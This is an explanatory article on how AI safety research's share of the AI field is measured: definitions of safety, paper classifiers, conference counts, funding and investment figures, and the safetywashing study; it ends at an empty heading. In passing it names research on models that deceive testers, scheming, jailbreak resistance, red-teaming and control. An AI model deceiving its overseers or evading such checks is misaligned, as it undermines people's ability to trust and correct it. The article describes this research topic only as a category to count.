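# AI safety growth compared with the growth of the AI field and AI investment

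## How a field can grow and still lose share

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm through misuse or malfunction. The field has grown quickly since about 2015 in researchers, papers and grant money. AI as a whole has also grown quickly, and the two kinds of growth are easy to confuse.

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, more than doubled its commitments to the field, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Private investment in AI companies grew faster, from $151 billion to $345 billion, according to data from the firm Quid in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Coefficient Giving's commitments therefore fell from 0.111% of that investment to 0.102%.

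### AI, capabilities and the two senses of safety

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as machine-based models or systems that can do tasks that typically require human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI in which programs learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. It underlies the chatbots and image generators that most people now mean by "AI".

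A system's capabilities are the tasks it can do and how well it does them. Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, for instance through a better training algorithm or a model that can write software for longer without help. Plenty of AI research is neither capabilities research nor safety research. A team that trains an existing kind of model to read X-rays is applying AI, and its paper adds to the size of the AI field without adding much to what AI can do. Comparing safety research with capabilities research therefore gives a different answer from comparing it with the whole AI field.

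"Safety" also needs more than one definition. AI safety (broad) means any research on preventing unintended, unreliable, unfair or harmful behaviour of AI systems. This includes fairness, explainability (whether people can tell why a system gave the output it did) and robustness (whether a system still behaves well when its inputs are unusual or hostile). The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a similar definition in *How we define AI safety*. Under ETO's definition, a paper on bias in training data counts as safety research, but a paper on a more accurate training method probably does not, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

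AI safety (narrow) means work on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Its main topics are alignment (getting a system to use its capabilities as humans intend), oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. A study of whether a model deceives its testers is safety research in both the narrow and broad senses, but a study of bias in credit scoring is safety research only in the broad sense.

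ETO warns that readers with a narrower definition of safety may have in mind a different body of research from the one it counts. Use of the term has also changed over time. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* noted that it had widened beyond existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) to include matters such as bias, a change that some people in the field criticised and others praised. Bengio and colleagues have instead narrowed the scope of their report, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in its 2025 edition but excludes them in 2026. A count based on the label can therefore rise or fall even when the research being done stays the same.

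### Shares, ratios and growth rates

A share is a part divided by the whole. If 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, safety's share is 2%. A ratio can compare any two quantities, so the ratio of safety papers to other papers is 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The distinction hardly matters when the share is small, but one safety researcher for every three others is a share of 25%, which some people mistakenly write as 33%.

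Coefficient Giving's 0.102% is strictly a ratio rather than a share, because its $351 million in philanthropic grants is not part of the $345 billion in private investment. The term "safety share" usually covers both, and both are the safety quantity divided by the matching quantity for AI, as a percentage.

A growth rate is the change over a period divided by the starting value. Growth of 100% is a doubling, and growth of 312%, a figure that appears below, means that a quantity became a little over four times as large. The share then follows from the two growth rates:

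new share = old share × (1 + safety's growth rate) ÷ (1 + the field's growth rate)

Safety's share of the AI field rises only if safety grows faster than the field as a whole. If they grow at the same rate, the share stays the same, and if safety grows more slowly, the share falls, even if safety is growing quickly. In the opening case, commitments grew by 109% and investment by 127.5%. Dividing 2.09 by 2.275 gives about 0.92, so commitments as a fraction of investment fell by about 8%.

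A result that close depends on counting the same thing in both years. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at about $400 million. That estimate is based on the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, while the funder calculates its own total differently. Comparing the $400 million with the funder's own figure of $168 million for 2024 would suggest that the fraction had risen to 0.116%.

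The invented figures below show how the number of safety papers can rise while safety's share of the field falls. The whole field publishes 10,000 papers in the first year and 15,000 in the second, a 50% increase. Safety starts at 200 papers.

| | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 9,800 | 2.0% | 9,600 |
| Year 2, if safety grows 100% | 400 | 14,600 | 2.7% | 14,200 |
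| Year 2, if safety grows 50% | 300 | 14,700 | 2.0% | 14,400 |
| Year 2, if safety grows 25% | 250 | 14,750 | 1.7% | 14,500 |

When safety doubles, it gains share but still ends the year further behind the rest of the AI field in absolute terms. The gap narrows only if safety adds more papers in a year than the rest of the field combined, which an area with 2% of the total will almost never do. The same is true of nearly every small part of a growing field, so a widening gap is poor evidence that priorities have changed.

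Real counts show the same pattern. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks, looked at three large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Those percentages imply roughly 6,100 papers on other subjects in 2022 and 14,700 in 2025, so the gap between safety and other papers more than doubled while safety's share rose by a third. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), the fastest-growing subject, went from about 900 to about 9,000 at the same venues. Safety therefore gained share overall but fell from about 67 papers for every 100 on generative AI in 2022 to about 22 in 2025.

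The formula can also give the growth of the field when a source reports only the growth of safety and of its share. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers at the venues it studied) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That is about 38 times as many papers and 13 times the share, so the venues must have published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. *Whose Safety?* counted AI ethics papers separately, and they rose from 318 to 1,213 while staying between 5% and 7% of the total. The growth of the venues explains most of this increase, but very little of the increase in safety papers. The 38-fold increase in safety papers is sensitive to the small 2020 count, however. If the classifier had missed another 34 safety papers that year, the increase would be 19-fold.

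A field's share can also be low without falling. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research as a whole had grown too. The 2% is a rounded figure for the end of the period, so it doesn't show whether the share had risen, say from 1.6%, or fallen, say from 2.4%.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of people working in AI safety on a given day. A flow is an amount per period of time, such as the papers published or dollars invested in a year. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) measures stocks, counting organisations and full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

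The numerator and denominator of a share must count the same kind of thing over the same period. ETO's figure of about 45,000 safety articles covers the six years from 2018 to 2023, so dividing it by a single year's AI articles would inflate the share several times over.

A field's share of the workforce also responds slowly to changes in its share of recruits. Suppose that AI employs 100,000 researchers, 1,000 of them in safety, and that in the next year 20,000 people join and nobody leaves. If 600 of the newcomers go into safety, the field gets 3% of the year's recruits, but its share of the workforce rises only from 1% to 1.33%. A news report about that year could cite either figure, and in a period of rapid change the two can stay far apart for a long time.

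Pledges of money are harder to compare. Bengio and colleagues judge that known investments in societal resilience (the ability of institutions and infrastructure to absorb and recover from harms) are small beside overall AI investment. The sums they list include a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI during 2024, and pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, a data-centre project. Only the $33.9 billion covers a single year. The Stargate pledges would come to $125 billion a year if spent evenly. The $25 billion has no stated period and covers other causes besides resilience, so it could be a large yearly sum or a modest one. The judgement may well be right, but those figures aren't enough to compute a share.

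### The milestones

Arguments about when AI and AI safety took off usually refer to a few dates.

- 2014–2015: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others warn publicly about advanced AI, and an open letter of January 2015 calls for research on making it safe and beneficial.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beats the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- Mid-2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model that writes fluent text and picks up new tasks from a few examples.
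- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT, which brings language models to the general public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, and about a week later an open letter asks laboratories to pause the training of stronger systems for at least six months.
- Late 2024: OpenAI's o1 begins a run of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.
- 2025–2026: AI agents, systems that use tools and pursue goals with little human oversight, come into wide use.

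Research output can jump sharply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Some of the dates also mark events in AI safety's own history, since the letters of 2015 and 2023 were partly about safety research and drew attention to it. If safety papers jump after March 2023, the new model, the alarm about it, or both could be the cause.

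### Why people argue about the share

Much of the interest in a field's share comes from arguments about neglectedness. If each additional researcher or dollar achieves a little less than the one before, newcomers do the most good where few others work, and a tiny share looks like a sign that few do. Coefficient Giving reasons this way when it says its grants should go to problems that are important and neglected.

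Diminishing returns depend on how much work people have already done, so a thousand safety researchers face the same returns whether the rest of AI employs 50,000 people or 500,000. Safety's share of the field matters only if the need for safety work grows along with AI, for example because each new kind of system brings new faults, or because safety teams must compete with capabilities teams for the same people and chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses an extreme form of this premise. Its model of how a laboratory divides its computing power assumes that what the laboratory learns about safety depends only on the share that goes to safety research, so doubling every budget would leave safety learning unchanged. For some work the opposite seems more plausible. A published technique for catching a deceptive model is useful to everyone who reads about it,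 however many chips the industry has bought since.

Policy demands often imply a share without naming one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026 with the stated purpose of driving investment in safety research "so that it keeps pace with capabilities advancement". Taken literally, keeping pace means growing at the same rate, which would hold safety's share at its present level, so anyone who thinks that level is too low would have to ask for more. The growth required also depends on what safety is compared with. The same document puts growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year, and to match that, safety budgets would have to grow more than fivefold in twelve months.

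Some complaints that safety is lagging are based on measures other than people or money. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) concludes that responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI capability, citing patchy reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks and a rise in documented AI incidents from 233 in 2024 to 362. Both problems could get worse even in years when safety's share of researchers and funding rises.

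It is also disputed whether AI safety grew because AI as a whole did or for reasons of its own. The usual first step is to compare safety's size with what it would have been at a constant share of AI research, but the sources give different results. ETO's 2% figure suggests that safety grew along with AI. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that safety's share of accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose more than 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. These findings could both be correct, since ETO applied a broad definition to English-language AI articles of every kind, while the conference count covers three selective venues and runs three years later. Even a clear gain in share would not settle the cause, because ChatGPT drew newcomers into every part of AI and may have drawn proportionately more into safety. In a count of papers, that effect would be hard to distinguish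 from the work of funders and training programmes.

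## Deciding what counts as AI safety

There is no official list of AI safety research. ETO points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no category in the main research repositories, so anyone who counts safety work must first decide what to include. People have done this by the name of the organisation, by keywords, with a trained classifier, by having a language model classify abstracts, and by accepting researchers' descriptions of their own work.

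### Organisation names and keywords

The simplest rule is to count everything that comes from organisations known for safety work. It needs only a list of names, but it suits counts of staff better than counts of papers, because it would probably miss many papers. When about 2,300 safety papers from the 2026 conference tracker that found a 25-fold rise in safety's share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were checked against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, only about 600 had a confirmed link. The count also depends on what kind of link is required. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but had at least one author on 107.

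A keyword search finds safety work wherever people do it, provided they use the expected words. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its goals from people. Their list included "adversarial example", "human feedback" and any word beginning with "interpretab". They left out "distributional shift" (when a model is used on data unlike its training data) because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning. The list had no terms for bias or fairness.

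Toner and Acharya used these words to find clusters, groups of papers linked by citations, so they also found related papers that used different vocabulary. The search first produced 42 clusters, including work on spelling correction, probably because the list contained "error correction". They cut the 42 to eight by reading titles and then samples of abstracts. This method still missed any safety paper in a cluster mainly about something else. Relevance was also hard to judge. For one cluster on reward learning, the brief gives the relevant share as 81% in its main text and 56% in its appendix.

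### ETO's definition and classifier

ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world, with "minimal adverse side effects". If developers have not stated their intentions, ETO assumes they do not want outcomes that a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates therefore fails at its intended function, and research on that failure counts as safety research. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, so the definition excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments.

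ETO's definition of AI safety includes robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring, testing and even the training of users. It excludes most privacy research, arguments about what fairness ought to mean, research agendas, and studies of the safety field itself. Papers on public policy are less likely to qualify. Although the definition is broad, it would ordinarily exclude some work that a narrow one includes, such as a research agenda for aligning advanced AI.

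ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles, explains how the definition becomes a count:

1. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not.
2. The developers wrote 83 rules of thumb, called labelling functions. Most of them look for particular words, venues or years.
3. Software combined the verdicts of these rules into rough labels, including labels for 15,000 AI articles that nobody had marked by hand.
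4. The developers trained a classifier on the rough labels, tested it against the hand-made ones, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

Other researchers independently judged 256 of the hand-marked articles using the same written definition, and agreed with the first verdict 75% of the time. The classifier had a precision of 73.1%, which is the share of articles it labelled as safety that people had also marked as safety. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about a fifth of the articles that people had marked as safety.

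Those two errors nearly cancel in the test data, where the classifier would label about 109 articles as safety for every 100 real ones. They may not cancel in the whole corpus, because ETO took some of its hand-marked articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety was probably much more common among them than in AI research overall. If 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles were about safety, the classifier would find 1,596 of them at the published recall. If it also mislabeled 1% of the other 98,000, it would add 980 wrong ones, and 38% of the articles it labeled as safety would be wrong.

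The 1% is only an illustration, but errors of this kind distort trends. False positives grow with the AI field, whether or not safety research does, so they make changes in safety's share look smaller. With the same error rates, a true doubling from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 1.8% to 2.6%.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can apply a written definition without thousands of training examples. The conference tracker's makers gave the title and abstract of every accepted paper to one such model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and had it choose between four classes:

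- AI safety, which covers frontier models (the most advanced ones) and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The tracker's numerator includes only papers in its AI safety class, so it is much closer to the narrow sense of safety than ETO's is. Two of the other classes contain much of what ETO would count as safety. The "general capabilities" class includes everything left over, such as mathematical theory and models that read X-rays, so it is much broader than capabilities research.

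The language model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subdomains and scored how central safety is to each paper on a seven-point rubric. Interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness account for 1,412 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 61%. The other subdomains are red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), safeguards, scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, multi-agent safety, scheming and deception, agent foundations, policy and governance, control, strategy and forecasting, model organisms (models deliberately given a fault so researchers can study it), biorisk and AI welfare.

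Other projects use language models to decide which papers count as AI safety. *The Guardrail*, a website that tracks new preprints, uses Gemini 3 Flash to filter them and sort them into ten areas, which include robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback but not fairness. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as safety. Its author acknowledges that the result is biased towards the starting papers and underrepresents blog posts.

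### What researchers say about their own work

Conferences often ask authors to choose a subject area when they submit a paper. *AI CV top conference paper distribution* (2026), a compilation of accepted papers, lists "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" as a single official area. A count based on that area would include papers on privacy methods and miss safety papers submitted under "foundation or frontier models, including LLMs". The compilation also has no official area for 32.2% of its papers. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, has more detailed records of ICML papers, with 84 primary areas as well as keywords.

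People who identify with the safety community tend to describe it by technical topic. *ML Safety Social* (Tamirisa and Bharathi, 2025), an invitation to a meet-up at ICLR, gives interpretability, adversarial robustness and alignment as examples of the community's work. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of teaching models human-aligned objectives.

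### Four test cases

Methods for deciding which papers count as AI safety disagree about four kinds of paper. The first covers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The second covers the adversarial robustness of image classifiers, and tries to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling a system. The third is a fairness audit, which measures whether, for example, a lending system treats some groups worse than others. The fourth examines how a language model represents grammar and does not mention safety.

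| Numerator built from | RLHF | Robustness of image classifiers | Fairness audit | Interpretability with no stated safety aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation names | Only if a listed organisation took part | Only if a listed organisation took part | Only if a listed organisation took part | Only if a listed organisation took part |
| Keywords and clusters (Toner and Acharya) | Yes, with doubts | Yes | No | Depends on its cluster |
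| Trained classifier (ETO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model (conference tracker) | Usually | Sometimes | No | Often |
| Subject area chosen by authors | Depends on the authors | Depends on the authors | Probably | Probably not |

The entries for ETO follow its definition, and its classifier will get some papers wrong. Papers on RLHF are particularly at risk of being misclassified, because ETO is less likely to accept articles that rely on benchmark gains to make their case. Toner and Acharya included reward learning but found it an awkward fit, because much of the work they saw was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The tracker's "alignment training" subdomain suits most papers on RLHF, though a paper presenting RLHF as a way to build a more useful chatbot could be classified under general capabilities.

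Two schemes can both list robustness as a topic and still classify papers on it very differently. One of Toner and Acharya's clusters has 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. The tracker has an adversarial robustness subdomain, but it found only 105 safety papers of any kind at the three conferences in 2020–2022. Its language model probably put most papers on fooling image classifiers in the reliability class.

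The interpretability paper on grammar is the hardest to place. Toner and Acharya looked for research that aimed to make AI systems easier to understand, and a paper can pass that test without mentioning safety. They excluded a cluster of methods that help interpretability but that researchers often pursue for other reasons. They also excluded a language-processing cluster that mixed work on how models represent language with general work on building and testing them, so the grammar paper would count only if it fell in a different cluster. The tracker treats interpretability as a safety subdomain but puts explainability in a different class, and which one a paper falls under may depend on a sentence in its abstract.

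### Capabilities work under a safety label

Some research on safety topics may do little except make models more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this is true of the benchmarks that safety researchers use. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This factor accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score.

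Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely models' capability rankings matched their rankings on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They used the same method for image classifiers, measuring capability by accuracy on a standard image set.

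| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Hard questions used in oversight research (GPQA, QuALITY) | 77.7%, 88.8% |
| Naturally confusing images (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Images altered to fool a classifier (PGD) | −41.8% |
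| Resistance to jailbreaks (three attack sets) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Social bias (three benchmarks) | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer can raise scores on those benchmarks by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Their results weigh against counting RLHF as safety research and in favour of counting most bias research. For image robustness, the answer depends on the benchmark. The researchers did not test interpretability, which has no well-established benchmarks. A safety count limited to areas whose benchmarks correlate weakly with general capability would therefore include fairness work, which narrow counts usually leave out, and exclude much of the alignment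 and oversight work that narrow counts include.

That would be a mistake, because the correlations describe benchmarks across different models, while most papers test a method. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but researchers can still use it to isolate an improvement in calibration when they compare two methods on the same model. Similarly, oversight researchers use hard science questions to test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger system.

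Ren and colleagues reply that researchers rarely keep up such careful practice once a benchmark becomes popular, and that existing evaluations of oversight don't separate it from general ability. They also argue that safety researchers should leave alone the problems that larger models will solve anyway. That is a good reason to question the value of some safety research, but a count of safety research measures effort, including effort on problems that scaling would have solved. The sensible response is to publish the count with and without the disputed areas.

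Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) later used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the risks in the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the Act, 61.6% tested whether models make things up and 31.2% tested reliability. The study did not test the correlations, but its results suggest that much evaluation concentrates on qualities close to accuracy, where Ren and colleagues found a large overlap with capability.

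Relabelling ordinary work as safety research is a bigger problem for trends than for a single year's count. Ren and colleagues describe three ways it happens: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers frame proposals to appeal to funders. ETO's classifier and the tracker's language model both work from titles and abstracts, where such framing is most visible, so changes in which labels are fashionable affect both.

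The tracker's data are consistent with some relabelling. Five of its nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a listed safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Researchers from outside the established safety community wrote most of the new papers, but they may have taken up new problems or described old ones differently. A study could test this by giving judges the methods and results of papers from both periods, without the abstracts, and checking whether the judges classify the same kinds of experiment as safety in each.

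### A checklist for stating a numerator

Someone else can reproduce a numerator if its publisher supplies the following:

- The full definition, including exclusions, with a ruling on each of the four test cases.
- The database or venues, the years and languages covered, the date of the download, and whether preprints and workshop papers count. Databases change: Toner and Acharya's clusters no longer existed in their original form when the brief came out.
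- The part of each paper used: title, abstract or full text.
- The complete keyword list, the labelled training examples, or the exact language model, version and prompt.
- The rule for papers that fit more than one class, with a strict count and a generous one.
- The error rates, from a random sample of the same database that at least two people have labelled. The sample should include early and late years, since a method may work better on recent vocabulary.
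- The list of papers counted. The tracker's makers published theirs with the language model's reasoning for each paper. ETO can't release its corpus because of licensing, but ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes safety tags made with the same classifier for works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.
- A fresh count of every year whenever the definition, database or model changes.

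## Choosing a measure of the size of the AI field

Calculating AI safety's share of the AI field requires a measure of the field's size. Possible measures include publications, conference attendance, number of researchers, investment and computing power, which have grown at very different speeds. AI publications took eleven years to grow two and a half times, while investment in AI companies more than doubled in 2025 alone.

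### All AI publications

The broadest measure of research output is the number of AI publications in a year. Stanford HAI counts them in the OpenAlex catalogue, using software called the CSO Classifier to identify English-language computer science papers on AI. The software compares each title and abstract with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. By this count, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of just under 9% a year. Growth slowed to 6.3% in 2024.

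ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a faster growth rate, about 17% a year, based on a 121% rise in annual output between 2017 and 2022. It counted about 1.2 million AI articles with English titles or abstracts over that period, an average of 200,000 a year, which is in the same range as Stanford HAI's totals. Some of the gap in growth rates probably comes from the years covered, since Stanford HAI's average includes slower years such as 2024. The two also use different databases and classifiers, and Stanford HAI counts only computer science.

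Publication counts capture university research best and miss work that companies don't publish. Among 2024 publications with known author affiliations, academia produced 68.1% and industry 11.5%. Yet industry produced 91.6% of the notable AI models released in 2025, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, whose list of notable models Stanford HAI uses. Industry contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Companies may be doing less citable research, but it seems more likely that they are publishing less of what they do. If they hold back capabilities results but still publish safety results, safety's share of publications will be higher than its share of the research.

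The total also includes a great deal of applied work, and the topic figures are easy to misread when used to count only part of the total. Stanford HAI's text gives machine learning 37% of AI research in 2024, but that is its share of all the topic labels in the chart, and a paper can have several. About 196,000 of the 258,000 publications, or 76%, have the machine learning label. The text's figure for journals, 62.8% of publications, also doesn't match the chart, which shows 124,000 journal articles, or about 48%.

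Country totals are even less reliable. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of the 2024 publications, so the shares it gives for China (17.8%) and the United States (7.3%) are probably both too low. A publication with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

### Main-conference papers and attendance

The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS is a much narrower measure. It covers peer-reviewed work in the kind of machine learning research that most new AI systems come from. It leaves out journal and workshop papers, most applied research and anything a company does not submit. It also depends on how many papers the organisers choose to accept.

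The number of accepted papers has grown faster than the number of AI publications as a whole. As calculated earlier, the venues in *Whose Safety?* published nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The true increase could be anywhere from 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold, because the study rounded safety's 2020 share to 0.5%. The venues in *Brainrot*, which include language-processing conferences, published about 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

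The conference tracker allows a rough check on the field's growth. From 2019 to 2026, its count of safety papers grew about 106-fold and their share of all papers grew more than 25-fold, so the total number of papers must have grown roughly fourfold. NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences, announces its papers late in the year, so a 2026 count made before then would omit them and understate the growth.

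Conference attendance measures interest in the field, including among students, recruiters and engineers who publish nothing. Stanford HAI puts total attendance at the major AI conferences at 101,120 in 2025. NeurIPS had 26,380 attendees, ICLR 11,040 and ICML 8,000, together 45% of the total. The total counts visits, not people, so a researcher who went to all three is counted three times. It also includes 6,330 attendees at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, which is missing from the report's list of 16 conferences, so adding up only the listed conferences would give a total about 6% too low.

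The years 2020 to 2022 are poor starting points for measuring growth in conference attendance, because many conferences moved online during the pandemic and people could attend without travelling. Stanford HAI, whose totals combine virtual, hybrid and in-person attendance, attributes a spike in ICML's attendance in 2021 to that year's virtual format. A growth rate that starts in 2021 will therefore look too low, and one that ends there will look too high. Conference organisers also say that virtual attendance is hard to measure exactly.

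Holding a conference at two sites causes a similar problem. NeurIPS met in both San Diego and Mexico City in 2025, and Stanford HAI gives one attendance figure for the conference. A second site lets more people attend, so part of any rise may reflect extra space, while limited space at a single site can hide growth in demand. Stanford HAI prints attendance figures only for 2025, so growth since 2015 or 2019 has to be estimated from its curves or calculated from the conferences' own records. To calculate a share, the most comparable figures would be in-person registrations at the same conferences in 2019 and 2025.

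### Researchers and company staff

A count of AI researchers worldwide would be the natural denominator for a count of safety researchers, but no census exists. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a firm that identifies people from visible work such as papers, datasets and models. The counts for the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart total about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 2025, including 220,520 in the United States. The data leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country.

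Zeki's method also counts people for whom AI is a small part of the job, such as a doctor who helped write one paper on using AI to read scans. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialisms in the data. Dividing safety FTEs by this headcount would understate safety's share of the field, because it counts each occasional contributor as one full person.

LinkedIn uses a broader definition, which Stanford HAI describes in its appendix. It counts members as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever had an AI job. This is useful for studying hiring, but many of those people do no research. Any growth rate for AI researchers depends on how they are defined, and people have probably become more willing to call themselves AI specialists as the field has grown.

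Research staff at frontier companies, the firms that build the most advanced models, are a far smaller group. They are a good comparison for those companies' safety teams, since both draw on the same pool of skilled people and the same budgets. The measure leaves out universities, public institutes and smaller companies, so it provides little information about AI research as a whole.

Growth in frontier research staff since 2015 or 2019 is hard to measure. Frontier AI companies do not regularly publish research headcounts, and their total headcounts include sales, legal and support staff. The set of companies has also changed. Anthropic, one of the main employers of safety researchers, was founded in 2021, so it has no 2019 figure and would be missing from a series limited to the companies that were leading in 2019.

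### Private and corporate investment

The investment figures in most public comparisons come from Quid. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Quid indexes more than 8 million company profiles, mainly from the Capital IQ database, and fills gaps with Crunchbase, another company database. It finds companies by searching their descriptions for topics and keywords.

Corporate investment is the total of private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Private investment includes venture capital, private equity and similar funding, but only for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. A small round still counts if the company's total funding has passed that threshold. Deals of undisclosed size add nothing to the total. In 2025 they made up 324 of the 5,505 private investment events.

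Stanford HAI's figures for corporate investment show a sharp rise, a fall and another sharp rise:

| Year | Corporate AI investment ($ billion) | Multiple of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.4 | 0.25 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 1.00 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 2.15 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 2.45 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 1.95 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 2.45 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 5.63 |

Corporate investment was 23 times as large in 2025 as in 2015. Private investment rose from about $58 billion in 2019 to $345 billion in 2025, a 5.9-fold increase. Private investment made up about 60% of the corporate total in 2025, so the two measures are not independent evidence of the field's growth.

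The largest omission is what established companies spend on their own AI. According to Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), which republishes the series adjusted for inflation, the series covers deals involving privately held AI companies and excludes publicly traded companies, internal research and development, capital expenditure and public funding. It therefore counts money that OpenAI raises from investors but not money that Google spends from its profits on its own models. A shift from in-house research to start-ups would raise the series' total even if overall spending stayed the same.

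The private investment figures also leave out Chinese government guidance funds, state-initiated funds that seek financial returns while serving the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid's total for private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion. The periods differ, but the missing money is large enough to matter for any worldwide comparison. Stanford HAI gives no yearly breakdown of the estimate, so it can't be added to the 2019 or 2025 figure.

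Money raised is a loose measure of research, because a company may spend a funding round over several years, and on salaries, sales and rented chips as well as research. Money spent on mergers and acquisitions, which came to $214 billion in 2025, mostly goes to the previous owners of companies for their shares. About 42% of private investment in 2025, or $143 billion, went to the category that covers AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, and the rest went to companies in areas such as medicine, robotics and data management. The first category combines governance with data centres and model building, so it can't be used to work out how much investors spent on safety.

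A few deals can greatly change total AI investment. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round made up nearly 12% of all private AI investment in 2025. Our World in Data warns that interest rates and investors' mood can also cause changes that have nothing to do with AI in particular. Investment can also be a poor measure of research, as when corporate investment fell by 44% in the two years after 2021 while the number of AI papers kept rising.

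Inflation affects growth rates but should cancel out in shares. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so corporate AI investment grew about 4.5-fold in real terms, compared with 5.6-fold in the published, unadjusted dollars. Our World in Data adjusts with the general consumer price index because there is no price index for AI goods and services. A safety budget in unadjusted dollars needs to be divided by investment in unadjusted dollars, because using the inflation-adjusted series would distort the trend.

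### Capital expenditure

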